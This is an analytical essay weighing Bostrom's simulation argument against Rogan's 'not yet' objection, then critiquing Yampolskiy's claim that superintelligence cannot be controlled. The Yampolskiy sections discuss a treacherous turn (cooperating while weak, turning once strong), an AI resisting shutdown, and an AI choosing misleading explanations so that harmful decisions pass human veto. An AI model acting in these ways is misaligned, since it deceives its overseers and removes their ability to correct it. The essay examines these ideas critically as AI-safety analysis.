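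The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to your place in the order of human births. About 100 billion people were born before you. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that only 200 billion people will ever live, and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. If you are a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your place in that order is a thousand times more likely with the smaller total. The odds therefore move from 5:95 to 5,000:95, and your 5% becomes about 98%.

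Bostrom said that he considers the argument inconclusive, and that most people suspect it contains a mistake but have found it hard to say where. The urn calculation is ordinary probability theory. The doubtful part is treating your birth as a random draw, which he calls the "self-sampling assumption", when you already know roughly what your number is. He was reluctant to reject the assumption because science seems to need something like it. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure any physical constant wrongly, through bad luck or hallucination. We trust our own measurements partly because we assume that we are among the many observers who measure correctly.

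Bostrom told Fridman that the simulation argument needs much less than this, because its indifference principle applies only to people who can't tell whether they are simulated. Rogan's reply in 2019 amounted to saying that he could tell.

At this point Fridman said that he too couldn't quite understand what it means to be an observer in these different cases. Bostrom asked him a simpler question, which was whether he is simulated or not, given that both groups of people exist. Fridman found that straightforward.

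Bostrom gave one more argument for the principle. If everyone with experiences like yours is simulated, you can be certain by logic alone that you are simulated too. As the simulated share rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, your confidence should therefore approach certainty. It would be odd, he said, if the chance that you are simulated stayed at 50% while one unsimulated person remained, then jumped to 100% when that person was gone. Rogan was certain that he lives in the original world, so his estimate would have to jump even further at that point, from 0% to 100%.

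## Whether Rogan's objection to the argument was sound

The FAQ on the simulation argument now includes a separate question on Rogan's objection, which Bostrom calls "Joe's notorious 'fourth option'". He says their discussion of the argument started around 1:17:00 and that this objection dominated the second half.

Rogan's objection can be made stronger. Someone in 1800 could be sure that people would one day fly without having any reason to think he was already flying. As far as we know, nobody has yet simulated even one conscious person. In any original history, some people must live before simulations exist, and everything we have observed fits the view that we are those people. So Bostrom seems to have left out the possibility that civilisations survive and run simulations, but we live too early to be in one.

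Rogan's objection mixes three claims that need different answers: that perhaps nobody will ever make simulations, that nobody has made any yet, and that we would see the technology if we were in a simulation.

### Perhaps nobody will ever make them

Bostrom's first two propositions already allow for this. Rogan did not believe either, because he expected simulations to come.

Rogan would have had a better case against looser versions of the argument. *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) sets out one that assumes that simulated civilisations are easy to imagine and that things so easy to imagine probably happen somewhere. One can reasonably question the second assumption. Bostrom doesn't need it, since he leaves open whether anyone runs simulations.

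Harris gives a more substantial defence of the second proposition than the usual suggestion that advanced civilisations would find simulations dull. He builds on Preston Greene's warning that a civilisation that runs ancestor-simulations could get its own world switched off. The computers in the original world have to power every simulation within a simulation. Eventually one more will overload them, or someone at a lower level will shut down the worlds that use too much computing power. No civilisation can be sure whether it is simulated or how near the limit is, so each has a selfish reason not to start.

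One might reply that civilisations often take foolish risks, as ours has with nuclear weapons and the climate. Harris attributes this mostly to ignorance and to the difficulty of acting together, since a country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full price for little of the benefit. But a civilisation that might be simulated has good reason to hold back regardless of what others do. He also thinks that civilisations that survive long enough to be able to run simulations have shown that they take such dangers seriously.

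Bostrom answers that the agreement would have to be almost universal, because a tiny fraction of reckless civilisations could still produce most of the people like us. Harris gives most civilisations a reason to abstain, but a reason of this kind seems very unlikely to persuade nearly all of them.

Rogan couldn't easily have used this argument anyway, because it should worry only people who think they might be simulated. A civilisation as sure as Rogan was that it lived in the original history could run as many simulations as it liked.

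### One original history and 1,000 replays

Suppose that a civilisation lives through its own 2019 and, centuries later, simulates its history 1,000 times. All 1,001 Rogans say that nobody has invented simulations yet. They are all right about the world they can see, but only the original Rogan is right about everything that exists. The simulated Rogans are wrong because they are mistaken about the date. Their studio calendar reads 2019, but it is centuries later in the civilisation that runs the computer.

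Bostrom grants in the FAQ that we could belong to a very early generation, before any simulated people exist. But by the indifference principle, Rogan's chance of being the original is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The man in 1800 was in a better position because he could see that he was on the ground.

Rogan might insist on counting only the people who exist now. An online post, *A Problem for the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues for this with an example of two rooms. Room B now holds 1,000 people and room A holds one, although over a longer period 100 trillion people have passed through A and only a billion through B. If you are in one of the rooms and have to bet on which, you should choose B, since almost everyone betting now wins that way. Now suppose that our descendants number 100 billion and run small simulations one at a time, each containing a billion people. Simulated people will eventually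 be the majority over the whole of history, but most people at any given moment are unsimulated, so the winning bet always seems to be that you are unsimulated.

Commenters on the post replied that you can count the people at a given moment only if you know which moment it is, and simulated people don't know the time outside the simulation. The 100 billion descendants in the example are also irrelevant to someone who appears to be living in 2019, because they know that they live in an advanced civilisation. If we count only people to whom it appears to be 2019, none of them is simulated during the original 2019, and all of them are while a replay of that year is running. Rogan's chance of being simulated is therefore either 0% or 100%, depending on the moment, and he could say which only if he already knew whether he was in the original 2019.

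"Not yet" would be a good objection to a similar argument. Bostrom imagines someone arguing that either almost no civilisation becomes able to make other planets habitable and seed them with life, or almost none chooses to, or we almost certainly live on such a planet ourselves. People on a seeded planet can work out the age of the universe as well as anyone else. If the universe turned out to be young, few civilisations would have had time to seed many planets before us, which would be some evidence that ours wasn't seeded. People in a simulation can't make this check, because the simulators choose how old the simulated universe looks.

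### Why seeing no simulations proves little

An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. People see no ancestor-simulations in either the original 2019 or a replay of it, so seeing none leaves the odds that Rogan is simulated at 1,000 to 1.

If the simulators had put the technology into half of their 1,000 replays, only 500 would look like our world, and the odds against Rogan being the original would fall to 500 to 1. For him to have an even chance, all but one of the replays would have to contain the technology.

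Most simulated people might never see the technology Rogan was waiting for. Simulators could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it began to. Bostrom points out that most civilisations might then be simulated ones that never run a real simulation of their own.

It also isn't clear what we should conclude if we did succeed. Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper that success would be very strong evidence that we are simulated. Harris thinks it would be evidence both for and against, because it would also show that nobody outside had stopped us and that the computers simulating us had not run out of power. It would therefore be evidence against our living in a simulation only if that simulation had such limits. Harris suspects that simulators would impose limits, so he leans towards treating success as evidence that we are not simulated. His view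 doesn't help Rogan, because if success would be evidence against our being simulated, our lack of success so far can't also be evidence against it.

### Whether simulated people have the same evidence

So far we have assumed that the original Rogan has no evidence that the other 1,000 lack. Philosophers disagree about this, and Weatherson comes closest to defending Rogan's certainty. In *Are You a Sim?* he thinks that even if more than 90% of people like us are simulated, a rational person may be very confident that she isn't.

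Bostrom's indifference principle looks like a case of a more general rule that if a certain share of people have some property, your confidence that you have it should equal that share. The rule can't hold for every property, because you know whether you like spaghetti westerns regardless of how many people do. So perhaps it applies only when you don't know whether you have the property.

Weatherson refutes this version with an invented property. He imagines a perfectly rational woman who stubbed her toe last night while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about the simulation argument. Probably nobody else has ever had that experience. He then defines a "suman" as anyone who is either unsimulated and has had the experience, or simulated and has not. Hardly anyone has had it, so nearly all sumans are simulated, and sumans make up more than 85% of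 everyone.

The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. Under the rule, she should be over 90% confident that she is simulated and over 85% confident that she is a suman. If both are true, she is a simulated person who has never had the experience. The probability that both are true is at least 75%, so she should be at least 75% confident that she didn't stub her toe that way, even though she knows that she did.

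It is hard to write a restriction that excludes properties that seem silly, like being a suman, but still lets the rule apply to being simulated. We might say that the rule doesn't apply when you know which kind of suman you would be. The woman does know this: she would be the unsimulated kind, because of her toe. But she also knows which kind of simulated person she would be, namely one who has had the experience, so the restriction also stops her from applying the rule to being simulated.

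Weatherson finds it more plausible that the rule sets your confidence before you have any evidence. Bostrom then has to assume that everything you later learn leaves the odds unchanged, and Weatherson gives several reasons to doubt this. Some philosophers think that a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a person who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. On that view, Rogan's evidence includes a real studio, which a simulated Rogan would not have seen. W. V. O. Quine thought that our evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs. A simulated person has no sense organs, so their evidence would differ from ours.

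Facts that aren't evidence separately can also be evidence together. If you toss two coins, you can't learn whether they match from either result alone, but you can from both. Weatherson says that even if we have no reason to think our experiences are more likely in an original history than in a simulation, this doesn't give us a reason to think they are equally likely in both.

Bostrom published a reply in 2005. In a summary on his web page, he says that Weatherson misinterprets the principle, gives no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and doesn't address the original paper's case for it. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, reports that Bostrom agrees with Weatherson on one point, that the principle is reasonable only before we take our other evidence into account. That leaves them disagreeing about whether anything we observe is evidence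 that we are not simulated.

The obvious problem with the claim that we see real objects and simulated people don't is that all 1,001 Rogans would make it with the same conviction, and 1,000 of them would be wrong. Philosophers who hold this view of evidence accept that consequence. They think that someone who sees a real dagger knows it is there, even though someone hallucinating one would feel just as sure. This is a long-standing dispute in the theory of knowledge, and the simulation argument is unlikely to settle it.

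In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson called his paper a refutation of Bostrom's argument. But in the paper he argues only that it is permissible to be confident that you are not simulated, without claiming that you have to be.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more broadly to a similar principle proposed by the philosopher Adam Elga. He thinks such principles usually confuse risk, where you know the odds, with uncertainty, where you don't. Knowing the proportion of people who are simulated, as we do in the case of the 1,001 histories, doesn't answer this objection, because you could know it without knowing that a fair lottery decided which person you would be.

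### Our own simulations and other people's

Rogan could also give a more practical reason to doubt that he is simulated. Historical records are incomplete, so our descendants could not reproduce 2019 exactly. Suppose they ran 1,000 simulations of that year and none included the particular mug on Rogan's desk. He could argue that simulated people don't see this mug, but he does, so he isn't one of them. He could also argue more simply that nobody lives inside a simulation that their own civilisation has yet to build.

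Both arguments are correct about the simulations that our own descendants will run, but simulated people could make the same arguments. People in one of the replays would have mugs of their own, and would expect any simulations they built later to get the mugs wrong. They would also be right that they don't live in those later simulations, but they would still be living in one that somebody else built. Bostrom says that if we are simulated, whoever built the computer is our "home" civilisation by definition, even if its members are nothing like us.

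This reply works, but it changes the argument. We began with one picture of the world, in which ours is the original civilisation and our descendants run the replays, so there was only one place we could be. The reply depends on comparing that world with other possible ones. In one world, the history that contains Rogan's mug is the original, and in each of 1,000 others it is a different replay. A mug is no likelier to appear in an original history than in a replay, so the 1,001 possibilities seem equally likely, and Rogan's chance of being in the original history is again 1 in 1,001.

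This is much harder to say when the differences are large. If our descendants planned to simulate only Neanderthals, we would have to ask how likely it is that some other species simulates human beings, and we know almost nothing about that. Bostrom admits that his method is more solid for ancestor-simulations, and that it is unclear whether any indifference principle covers people with very different experiences.

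Bostrom presented the principle in 2003 as a modest rule about which person you are. If it also requires a judgement about which possible worlds are likely, it is a stronger assumption than it seemed, and someone who judges differently can reasonably reach a different answer.

### Trusting the physics but not your hands

Birch argues that Bostrom trusts our evidence at one stage of the argument and ignores it at another. To show that mature civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations, Bostrom relies on what scientists have learned about the physical limits of computers. But his indifference principle applies only if we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, and therefore no evidence that we have real human hands. Our evidence that we have hands is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computers. If we accept both kinds, the principle no longer applies to us,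 and if we accept neither, we lose the reason to expect so many simulations.

Bostrom responds to doubts about the evidence by arguing that if we are in a simulation, his third proposition is already true. Birch disputes this, because the computers outside the simulation might be able to run only a few simulations, or only one. We could then be simulated even though most people are not. Birch would accept a longer list of possibilities, with "I am simulated" added as a fourth, but he denies that we can use it to decide how confident to be.

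To show why, he alters Bostrom's comparison with a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effect. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also learn that only non-carriers can rely on being told the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share could be anything, so it would be strange to conclude that you are at least 60% likely to be one. Our evidence about computers has the same defect, since it is reliable if we are not simulated but may be worthless if we are. This seems the most serious of the objections because it doesn't depend on a controversial theory of what we see.

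Crawford raises a different worry in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). According to some theories of the universe, random fluctuations will occasionally produce a conscious brain floating in space. This is extremely rare, but it could keep happening long after the last planet has gone, so over all of time these brains could outnumber everyone else. Reasoning like Bostrom's would then imply that you should believe you are one of them. Crawford concludes that the reasoning is flawed. Bostrom replies that the theories are at fault, and that cosmologists now mostly count it against a theory if it implies that most brains are of this kind.

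A newer paper, *Simulation Expectation* by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, offers a different argument that we are simulated, which he says is immune to both Birch's and Crawford's worries. Thomas first assumes that we are not simulated, in which case we can trust our evidence. Suppose that, on this evidence, there is a 1% chance that we will run 1,000 replays of our history and a 99% chance that we will run none. That is an average of ten simulated histories for each original one. Thomas infers from averages like this that we are probably simulated. In this example, the odds that we are simulated would be 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

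Someone who is sure she lives in the original history can avoid the argument's conclusion by giving up the 1%. If she would be so unlikely to be unsimulated in a world with 1,000 replays, she can conclude that there will be none. Bostrom (2003) draws much the same lesson from his own argument.

Rogan believed both that he was not in a simulation and that simulations were coming. He was mistaken to think that "not yet" reconciled the two beliefs, because every simulated Rogan could say it too. Weatherson and Birch each offer a way to hold both beliefs, and neither has been clearly refuted. But their arguments concern what counts as evidence and do not depend on when the first simulation is built.

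## Yampolskiy's case that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Bostrom's simulation argument leaves three possibilities open. Yampolskiy argues for a single conclusion, that people can't keep control of a superintelligence and so shouldn't build one. He published this argument well before he put it to Rogan in 2025. He doesn't set it out as a numbered list, but his papers, his 2024 book and his interview with Lex Fridman the same year support this reconstruction:

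1. Nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence is perfectly safe.
2. A superintelligence, once built, goes on acting indefinitely.
3. A single failure can be fatal to humanity, which then gets no second chance.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence, catastrophe is nearly certain.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Fridman asks Yampolskiy how likely it is that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers that controlling it would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He gives no figure. The 99.9% that people quote from this interview comes from Fridman's introduction, which summarises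 his guest's view as "99.99 and many more nines percent".

Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break the law of conservation of energy. For the comparison to hold, Yampolskiy needs an equally firm law against perpetual safety. He looks for one in mathematical proofs about what computers and their users cannot do.

### What he means by control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He deals only with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that handled this case would handle the easier ones too. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

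- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do them good.

His proof that explicit control is impossible uses a single order, "Disobey!" An AI can obey it only by disobeying, so whatever the AI does, it fails to follow the order. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Kurt Gödel's proof that some statements in mathematics are unprovable.

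The proof does show that no machine can carry out every order someone might think up, but this is a very weak result. A calculator can't divide by zero, and nobody considers it out of control for that reason. A year later, Yampolskiy partly conceded this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb. They mark the proof as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". They point out that it applies equally to humans, even to a person trying to control himself, and say that the other three kinds of control need more research.

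Yampolskiy has a different objection to delegated control, which is that the AI would be in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once proposed that a superintelligence should carry out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people might be so unlike us that serving them would amount to replacing us. They might even decide that having children is wrong, which would end the species. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that trade some safety for some control, or the reverse, without guaranteeing either.

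He compares our position under a superintelligence to a baby's. Parents are far more capable than their babies and usually look after them well, but the babies are not in control, "despite how it might feel sometimes to the parents". The comparison is a good description of what people might lose even if everything went well, but it isn't an argument that they would die. Yampolskiy acknowledges in the same paper that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". To get from loss of control to existential risk, he has to show that we couldn't make sure the superintelligence was kind.

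### Predicting and explaining a smarter machine

In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Yampolskiy devotes chapters to unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability before turning to uncontrollability. He argues that we can't fully predict what a superintelligence will do, understand its reasons or check its program. Being able to do any of these might let us trust it.

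Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy note that this rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and they ask how much predictability is enough. An amateur chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but he can predict that they will be legal and that he will lose. Safety often depends on rougher predictions like these. We would like to know whether a machine will ever attack people, but we may not need to know everything else it will do.

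When Fridman asked how an AI might kill everyone, Yampolskiy said he could only describe how he would do it. He compared this to squirrels planning to kill humans, who would never think of the methods that humans could. This is a fair answer to a request for details, but if we can't tell what a superintelligence would do, it is hard to see how we can be almost certain that it would destroy us.

Yampolskiy answers this in his 2020 paper, arguing that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds and that the first general AI will in effect be a random draw from the designs that are easiest to make. Fridman raised Yann LeCun's opposing view that AI doesn't just happen to us, because we build it and decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy replied that this used to be true, when programmers wrote the rules themselves. Developers now supply data and computing power, he said, let the system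 grow like a plant, and then test it to find out what it can do.

Yampolskiy is right that developers don't choose every detail of a modern AI system, but they do train it towards some kinds of behaviour and away from others, so a random draw is a poor model. Nearly every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, yet most books make sense because writers don't pick letters at random. Finding out how far training narrows the range of possible minds requires experiments, and counting the possible minds doesn't help.

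Unexplainability means that nobody can explain certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the only complete explanation of what a large model does is the model itself, which may have trillions of connections. Any shorter explanation, like a list of the top ten reasons somebody got fired, leaves something out. Brcic and Yampolskiy class unexplainability as unproven because it depends on treating an explanation as a mathematical proof.

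Brcic and Yampolskiy add a result of their own about explanations, but only sketch a proof. They consider an AI system that makes a decision and gives a simplified account of it to a person who can veto it. Many simplified accounts will fit the same decision. If the system gains by getting a harmful decision approved, it can choose the decision and the explanation together so that the harm doesn't show. The better its model of the person, the more harm it can get approved. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that this already happens without AI, in courts and in politics. But they find that the system's task is harder if a separate program explains its decisions, because the system then has to anticipate that program as well as the person. Their result is therefore a better argument against letting an AI explain itself than against oversight in general.

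### The halting problem and what it leaves open

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can solve every case of a stated problem. Yampolskiy told Fridman that his survey with Brcic covers about 50 of them, which "may or may not be relevant". Some concern trade-offs. For example, Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions at once, which matters if an AI is supposed to follow the wishes of everyone. Others concern what we can learn from limited data. The results most relevant to checking an AI come from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936.

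Some programs finish and stop, while others run for ever. It would be useful to have a perfect checker that could tell us which will happen, for any program and any input. Turing's result is that no such checker can exist, and one can prove it in four steps:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker.
2. Use it to write a new program called Contrary. When you feed Contrary the text of some program, it runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
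3. Now feed Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it isn't perfect, which contradicts step 1.

No program can always determine whether another program will stop. Yampolskiy reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can always determine whether another will harm people, either. They start with any program and build a second one that runs the first and does something harmful if the first ever stops. A perfect harm detector could then be used on the second program to find out whether the first one stops, so no such detector can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

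Particular programs can still be verified. For example, a program that prints one word and ends will obviously stop. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which he calls fully controllable, explainable and safe. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every possible game.

A checker can also avoid the contradiction if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It could approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. To get approval, engineers would have to write programs whose safety is easy to prove. Turing's proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could work out whether any program on it will stop, although this might take longer than the age of the universe.

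Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Russell says "we would be toast" if we had to control an intelligent machine from outer space, but we get to design the machine ourselves. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but argues that in practice the designers probably won't be people who care about safety. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to its safety workshop. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as everyone else, those 100 count as 1,000 out of about 10,900. He therefore gives the first general AI at most a 9% chance of being designed for safety from the start, and a 91% chance of being an "arbitrary" program of the kind Rice's theorem covers.

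Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of which company will build such a system or how much it will spend on safety. The calculation also uses "arbitrary" in a new sense. Rice's theorem applies when one method has to work for every program. It doesn't rule out verifying one particular program, even a carelessly written one, though the carelessness will probably make verification much harder in practice.

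Yampolskiy made a stronger case to Fridman without relying on the theorem. Engineers can check a fixed program, but a system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code may no longer have the properties they checked. It could also store part of its code elsewhere. Whether an action harms people depends on the outside world, including those people's states of mind, and nobody knows how to prove things about those. Any software used to check the system needs checking too. Yampolskiy proposed mathematical proofs of safety in 2011. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and others, develops the idea, and he praised the paper. But he now thinks that more effort will bring us closer to 100% certainty without ever reaching it.

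I think most engineers would agree with him about that, because it is also true of aircraft and bridges. Brcic and Yampolskiy draw the same modest conclusion from the proofs about deduction, which they say "deny 100%-guarantees for security". We fly in aircraft without such a guarantee, so if a superintelligence is different, the reason must be how long it acts or how much damage one failure does.

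### How quickly small errors add up

Yampolskiy told Fridman that even a very reliable system will fail if it makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. A slower system is enough to show why. Suppose it makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong. In ten minutes it makes ten billion decisions. If the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is

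$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^{10}} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995$$

or about 99.995%. At Yampolskiy's rate of a billion decisions a second, this takes ten seconds. To have only a 1% chance of making any error in a century at that rate, a system could get no more than about one decision in 300 billion billion wrong. No amount of testing could confirm a figure like that.

Software errors are often not independent, since one bug can spoil many decisions at once. If our slower system made the same number of errors on average, but in bursts of a million, a burst would come about once every million minutes, or nearly two years, and the chance of one beginning in any given ten minutes would be only about 0.001%. But dependence can also make matters worse, because if every copy of a system has the same flaw, no copy will catch another's mistake. Attackers also look for flaws instead of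 waiting for them to appear by chance, and Yampolskiy often points out that they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything.

More importantly, this is the chance of an error, and most errors don't kill anyone. The slower system would make about 53 million errors in a century. If one in a million were fatal to humanity, a catastrophe within that time would be practically certain. If one in a trillion were fatal, the chance would be about 0.005%. Yampolskiy's calculation shows that errors will happen, but the risk of catastrophe depends almost entirely on what fraction of them would be fatal, and he gives no estimate of that.

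### What "indefinitely" adds

The effect of time is easier to see if we consider the risk of catastrophe in each year rather than individual decisions. If this risk is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the total risk is about 63%. After 500 years it is over 99%. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

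But the risk need not be constant. If it starts at 1% and halves each year, the total for all future time is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which adds up to 2%. In an intermediate case, the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, but the total risk would take roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%.

| Risk in each year | Total after 100 years | Total for ever |
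|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving each year | 2% | 2% |

So even if a superintelligence would act forever, catastrophe is nearly certain only if the yearly risk stays high, or at least doesn't fall too quickly. A constant risk would have to be about 6.7% a year for the chance of catastrophe to reach 99.9% within a century.

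Yampolskiy has reasons for thinking that the risk won't fall. He told Fridman that ten times the computing power makes a more capable AI, but giving a safety organisation ten times the money wouldn't produce ten times the safety, so the gap between capability and safety keeps growing. In his 2020 paper, he adds that every safety measure introduces new weaknesses. He also thinks that whatever controls a superintelligence has to be at least as intelligent as it is, so we would need a second superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end.

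The claim about money and safety is the most useful of these, because researchers could test it. The endless chain of controllers is less convincing. Yampolskiy's own example of babies shows that a more intelligent creature can look after a less intelligent one's interests, although this is a result of evolution rather than anything the babies did. If developers could build one superintelligence that wanted to remain safe, it could help them with the next one, and the risk might fall quickly. Yampolskiy replies that this is a "catch-22", because they would already need a safe superintelligence to begin. That is a serious problem for the first system, but it is no reason to expect the same risk every year afterwards.

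Several of the people Yampolskiy quotes are more hopeful. Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of future suffering on a vast scale, argues that developers are free to choose an AI's goals and structure, that they need only one approach that works, and that they will probably spend far more on the problem once it becomes obvious. He put the chance of success at about 90%, then lowered it to 80% after considering other people's views. By success he meant only that AI systems would broadly do what their operators intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks we can learn little about how hard the problem is from our failure to solve it so far. He says clearly defined problems in computer science usually turn out to be either solvable within about ten years or provably impossible.

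Yampolskiy rightly complains that these are opinions, not proofs. But his own expectation that the risk will stay high is also an opinion, because the impossibility results don't show how risk changes from year to year.

### Whether there would be a second chance

Yampolskiy told Fridman that if a hacker steals your credit card number, you get a new card, but we can't get a new humanity. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which one can never return to any state one wants. By that definition, an error that people can fix is not a catastrophe, however much damage it does. Fridman spent much of the interview asking why we should expect errors that people can't fix.

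He began by saying that there is a big leap from making an AI do something its developers didn't intend to making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage from a failure is proportionate to what the system can do. A bad tic-tac-toe program loses a game and a bad spell-checker misspells a word, so an AI that could affect all of humanity could fail on that scale too. This shows that a superintelligence's failure could be fatal, but not that its first failure would be. A system that can do enormous damage can also make small mistakes, as people in charge of nuclear weapons do.

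Fridman then argued that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from each model what to expect of the next. He found it hard to believe that they could go from a system that helps write emails to one that destroys civilisation without noticing anything in between. Yampolskiy replied that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. He imagined a nine-month training run in which the model becomes superintelligent after two months, so that it is already dangerous by the time anyone tests it. He added that testers find only the abilities they think to look for. You could talk to a person who can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head and never discover it unless you asked.

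Good behaviour in tests may not last. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Yampolskiy thinks this can happen without any plan to deceive, just as a person brought up in a religion may abandon it after reading new books, or an employee who followed orders may stop doing so when he becomes the boss. He expects that a superintelligence might wait years, gathering resources and copying itself, before doing anything people would notice.

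I think this is his best answer to Fridman. We recover from most accidents because we notice them, and whatever caused them doesn't try to stop us from fixing the damage. An intelligent opponent takes away both advantages. But the answer depends on the superintelligence having aims that conflict with ours, and the calculations about random errors don't show that it would. Someone who thinks training can give an AI reasonably good aims will still expect most of its mistakes to be recoverable.

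Fridman hoped a limited disaster would persuade everyone to act. Yampolskiy thinks small disasters work like vaccines. He expects that if an AI accident killed 12 people, others would point out that smoking kills far more and carry on with a clear conscience. When Fridman said he had seen no significant damage from intelligent AI systems, Yampolskiy agreed there had been no terrible accidents. They were discussing the systems of 2024, whose record is weak evidence about more capable AI that acts on its own.

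Yampolskiy warns that a sufficiently capable AI might try to stop people from switching it off, as Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence implies. He cites proposals for systems that people could interrupt, but doubts that these would work for a superintelligence. In their later, more cautious survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the claim that we couldn't switch off an intelligent agent as unproven, and say that it holds only under limited assumptions.

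### Who has to prove what

At 1:36:44 in the interview, Yampolskiy complained that AI companies can release whatever they like while he has to explain how it will kill everyone. Car makers and drug companies have to show their products are safe before they sell them, and he wants the same rule for AI. Fridman replied that the technology is very new and that governments haven't caught up.

Publicity for the 2024 book turned this into a broader demand. According to the publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Yampolskiy believes nobody should develop AI without such a proof. Courthouse News likewise reported, in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, that he wanted researchers, companies and governments to stop developing AI. He told Fridman, more narrowly, that he opposes only general superintelligence and thinks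 we could get most of the benefits without it. He said he loves AI and wants people to keep building systems for particular jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

The comparison with drugs is a good reason to make developers provide the evidence, but it doesn't support the standard of evidence Yampolskiy asks for. A drug company runs trials to show that a medicine does more good than harm, and nobody expects it to prove that the medicine will never hurt anyone. Yampolskiy wants 100% safety forever because everyone's life is at stake, but he has also argued that no one can provide it. He told Fridman that he would pause development until developers acquired certain abilities, such as predicting and explaining everything a system does. He added that if he is right that they never can, the pause becomes a permanent ban. Bostrom also worries about extinction, but he considers the harm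 a long delay could do too.

Yudkowsky is no optimist about AI, but he objected to claims of impossibility long before Yampolskiy's paper, which quotes him. The claim that nobody can build a safe superintelligence covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a single counterexample would refute it. He thought that making such a claim without first studying the problem closely was disrespectful to human ingenuity. Yampolskiy believes he has now done that study. He predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail in some way, but he sets no date, so a mechanism that worked for a thousand years wouldn't prove him wrong.

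Developers who want to build a superintelligence should have to show that it is safe enough, because other people will bear the risk. Someone who says that catastrophe is nearly certain should also have to justify that estimate. If the developers can't show that it is safe enough, we have a good reason to stop them, but we still don't know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

Near the end of his paper, Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who thinks impossibility proofs are useful because if no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, we should try another kind. Yampolskiy has done this himself with the problem of what an AI should value. Since eight billion people will never agree on that, he proposes giving each of them a separate virtual world, so that an AI has to satisfy only one person at a time. He told Fridman that this is a much easier problem, though someone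 would still have to protect the computers that run those worlds.

He also urges other researchers not to give up, because they can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". This is hard to reconcile with his statement, earlier in the same paper, that there is no such thing as partial safety where human existence is at stake. If more effort makes a superintelligence safer, it lowers the yearly risk, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how far and how fast that risk falls.

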